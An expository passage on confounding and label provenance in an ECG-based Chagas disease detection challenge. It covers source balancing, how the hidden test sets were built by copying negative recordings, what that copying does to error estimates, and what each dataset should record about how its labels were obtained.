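The winners' initial submission already included cropping and shifting, so these can't explain the later rise in the hidden validation score from 0.395 to 0.445. The local score rose by only about 0.027. The larger gain on hidden data is encouraging, because removing false clues should help more there than on local data. But the team changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change produced the gain.

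### Changing the data

Balancing sources is easy if each one has both labels, but it matters which records a team drops. Suppose one hospital has 300 positives among 1,000 patients and another has 10 among 1,000. A team could lower the first hospital's prevalence to 1% by keeping only seven of its positives, which would leave 17 positives in all. Or it could raise the second hospital's prevalence to 30% by keeping only 23 of its negatives, which would leave 310 positives and 723 negatives. Keeping the positives is usually better, although the classifier's outputs will then be too high for a clinic where the disease is rare, so the team has to rescale them.

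Dropping both of the Challenge's single-class sources, PTB-XL (all negative) and SaMi-Trop (all positive), would stop models from using the source as a clue to the label. It would also remove every antibody-confirmed case from training, and Singstad and colleagues more than doubled their hidden score by adding SaMi-Trop to CODE-15%. Dropping only PTB-XL would remove 6% of the negatives and the difference between German and Brazilian data, but SaMi-Trop would still contain only positives.

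The best remedy is to collect negatives from the same clinics as the positives, which requires few tests. At a prevalence of 2%, testing 1,665 other patients from the SaMi-Trop clinics would find about 1,630 uninfected people, one for each of the 1,631 positive recordings. Researchers would have to choose these patients at random from everyone who had an ECG there on the same machines in the same years. If they took only healthy volunteers, the network could learn to detect who had volunteered, as the British audio classifiers learned to detect symptoms.

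Some recordings of this kind already exist. Before the organisers copied any negatives, REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 together had about 2,160 recordings from people with antibodies and 3,680 from people without. The 1,979 REDS-II recordings come from only 631 people. Releasing both sets for training would end their use as hidden tests, but ELSA-Brasil, the set closest to a national screening programme, could remain hidden.

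### How the organisers built the hidden sets

Reyna and colleagues gave all the hidden sources a prevalence of about 2% and randomly altered each recording's gain, noise, filtering and sampling rate. These measures make a recording's source much less useful as a clue to its label, but they do not remove differences between the infected and uninfected people within a source. In SaMi-Trop 3, the mean age fell from 58.4 to 56.4 when the organisers added copies of the negatives, which implies that the infected people were about seven or eight years older than the uninfected ones. A program could therefore improve its predictions on that source by using age.

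The copying also makes the sample look much larger than it is. Reaching 2% took about 55 versions of each negative recording in REDS-II, counting its validation and test parts together, and 19 in SaMi-Trop 3. The copies do not change the AUC on average, because it depends only on how the scores of the two groups compare. But a margin of error calculated as if all 53,444 recordings in SaMi-Trop 3 were independent would be far too narrow, because the negatives come from only about 2,760 different recordings. A better method is to resample the original recordings, keeping all the copies of each one together.

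Copying also preserves chance differences between samples. After copying, women made up 53.1% of the REDS-II validation set but 43.4% of the test set. Nearly all the records in both sets are copies of negatives, so the gap mostly reflects which few hundred uninfected people were assigned to each set.

Only the negatives had copies, and the organisers ran each program on the hidden recordings one after another, so a program that stored earlier recordings could also have identified the infected people as those without near-duplicates. There is no sign that any team tried this, but copying the positives equally often, or running each recording separately, would rule it out. Weighting each negative by 55 when calculating the score would give the same prevalence without any copies.

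### What to record for each label

Many of these repairs depend on information that datasets often leave out. The example file on the Challenge's web page gives a patient's age, sex, label and source, but has no line for how anyone obtained the label. Since each training source has its own kind of label, a careful reader can work it out from the documentation. This would be impossible for a hospital that had tested some patients and asked others. A dataset should record the following for each label:

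| What to record | Why a user needs it |
|---|---|
| Method: self-report, one antibody test, two tests, or assumed from place or date | To estimate the error rate and compare methods within a source |
| Whether staff asked the patient, and the answer | To separate "no" from "not asked" |
| Test names, cut-offs and any conflicting or borderline results | To find doubtful cases that others would exclude |
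| Date of the test or answer, and date of the recording | To detect infections found, caught or cured in between |
| Reason for testing or recruiting the patient | To correct for verification bias |
| Clinic, machine, original sampling rate and filters | To run a source-only baseline and evaluate within sources |

Privacy rules may stop a publisher from releasing exact dates or the names of small clinics, but a code for each clinic and the number of days between test and recording would usually be enough.

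Reporting guidelines already cover part of this. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, calls for researchers to define the outcome and explain how and when they assessed it. STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, extends an older one that calls for the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and the reason for choosing it. STANDING Together, a set of recommendations on bias in health datasets, is also meant for the people who publish the data, who should describe its origins and limitations. A team could follow the two checklists by writing in its paper that it assumed the German labels from geography, but the German patient's file would still contain only the word "False".

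If the label's history is in the same file as the recording, a model may train on it, as many early Challenge entries did with the names of the databases. Publishers can avoid this by keeping the history in a separate table for auditors, linked by record number, that the training program does not read.
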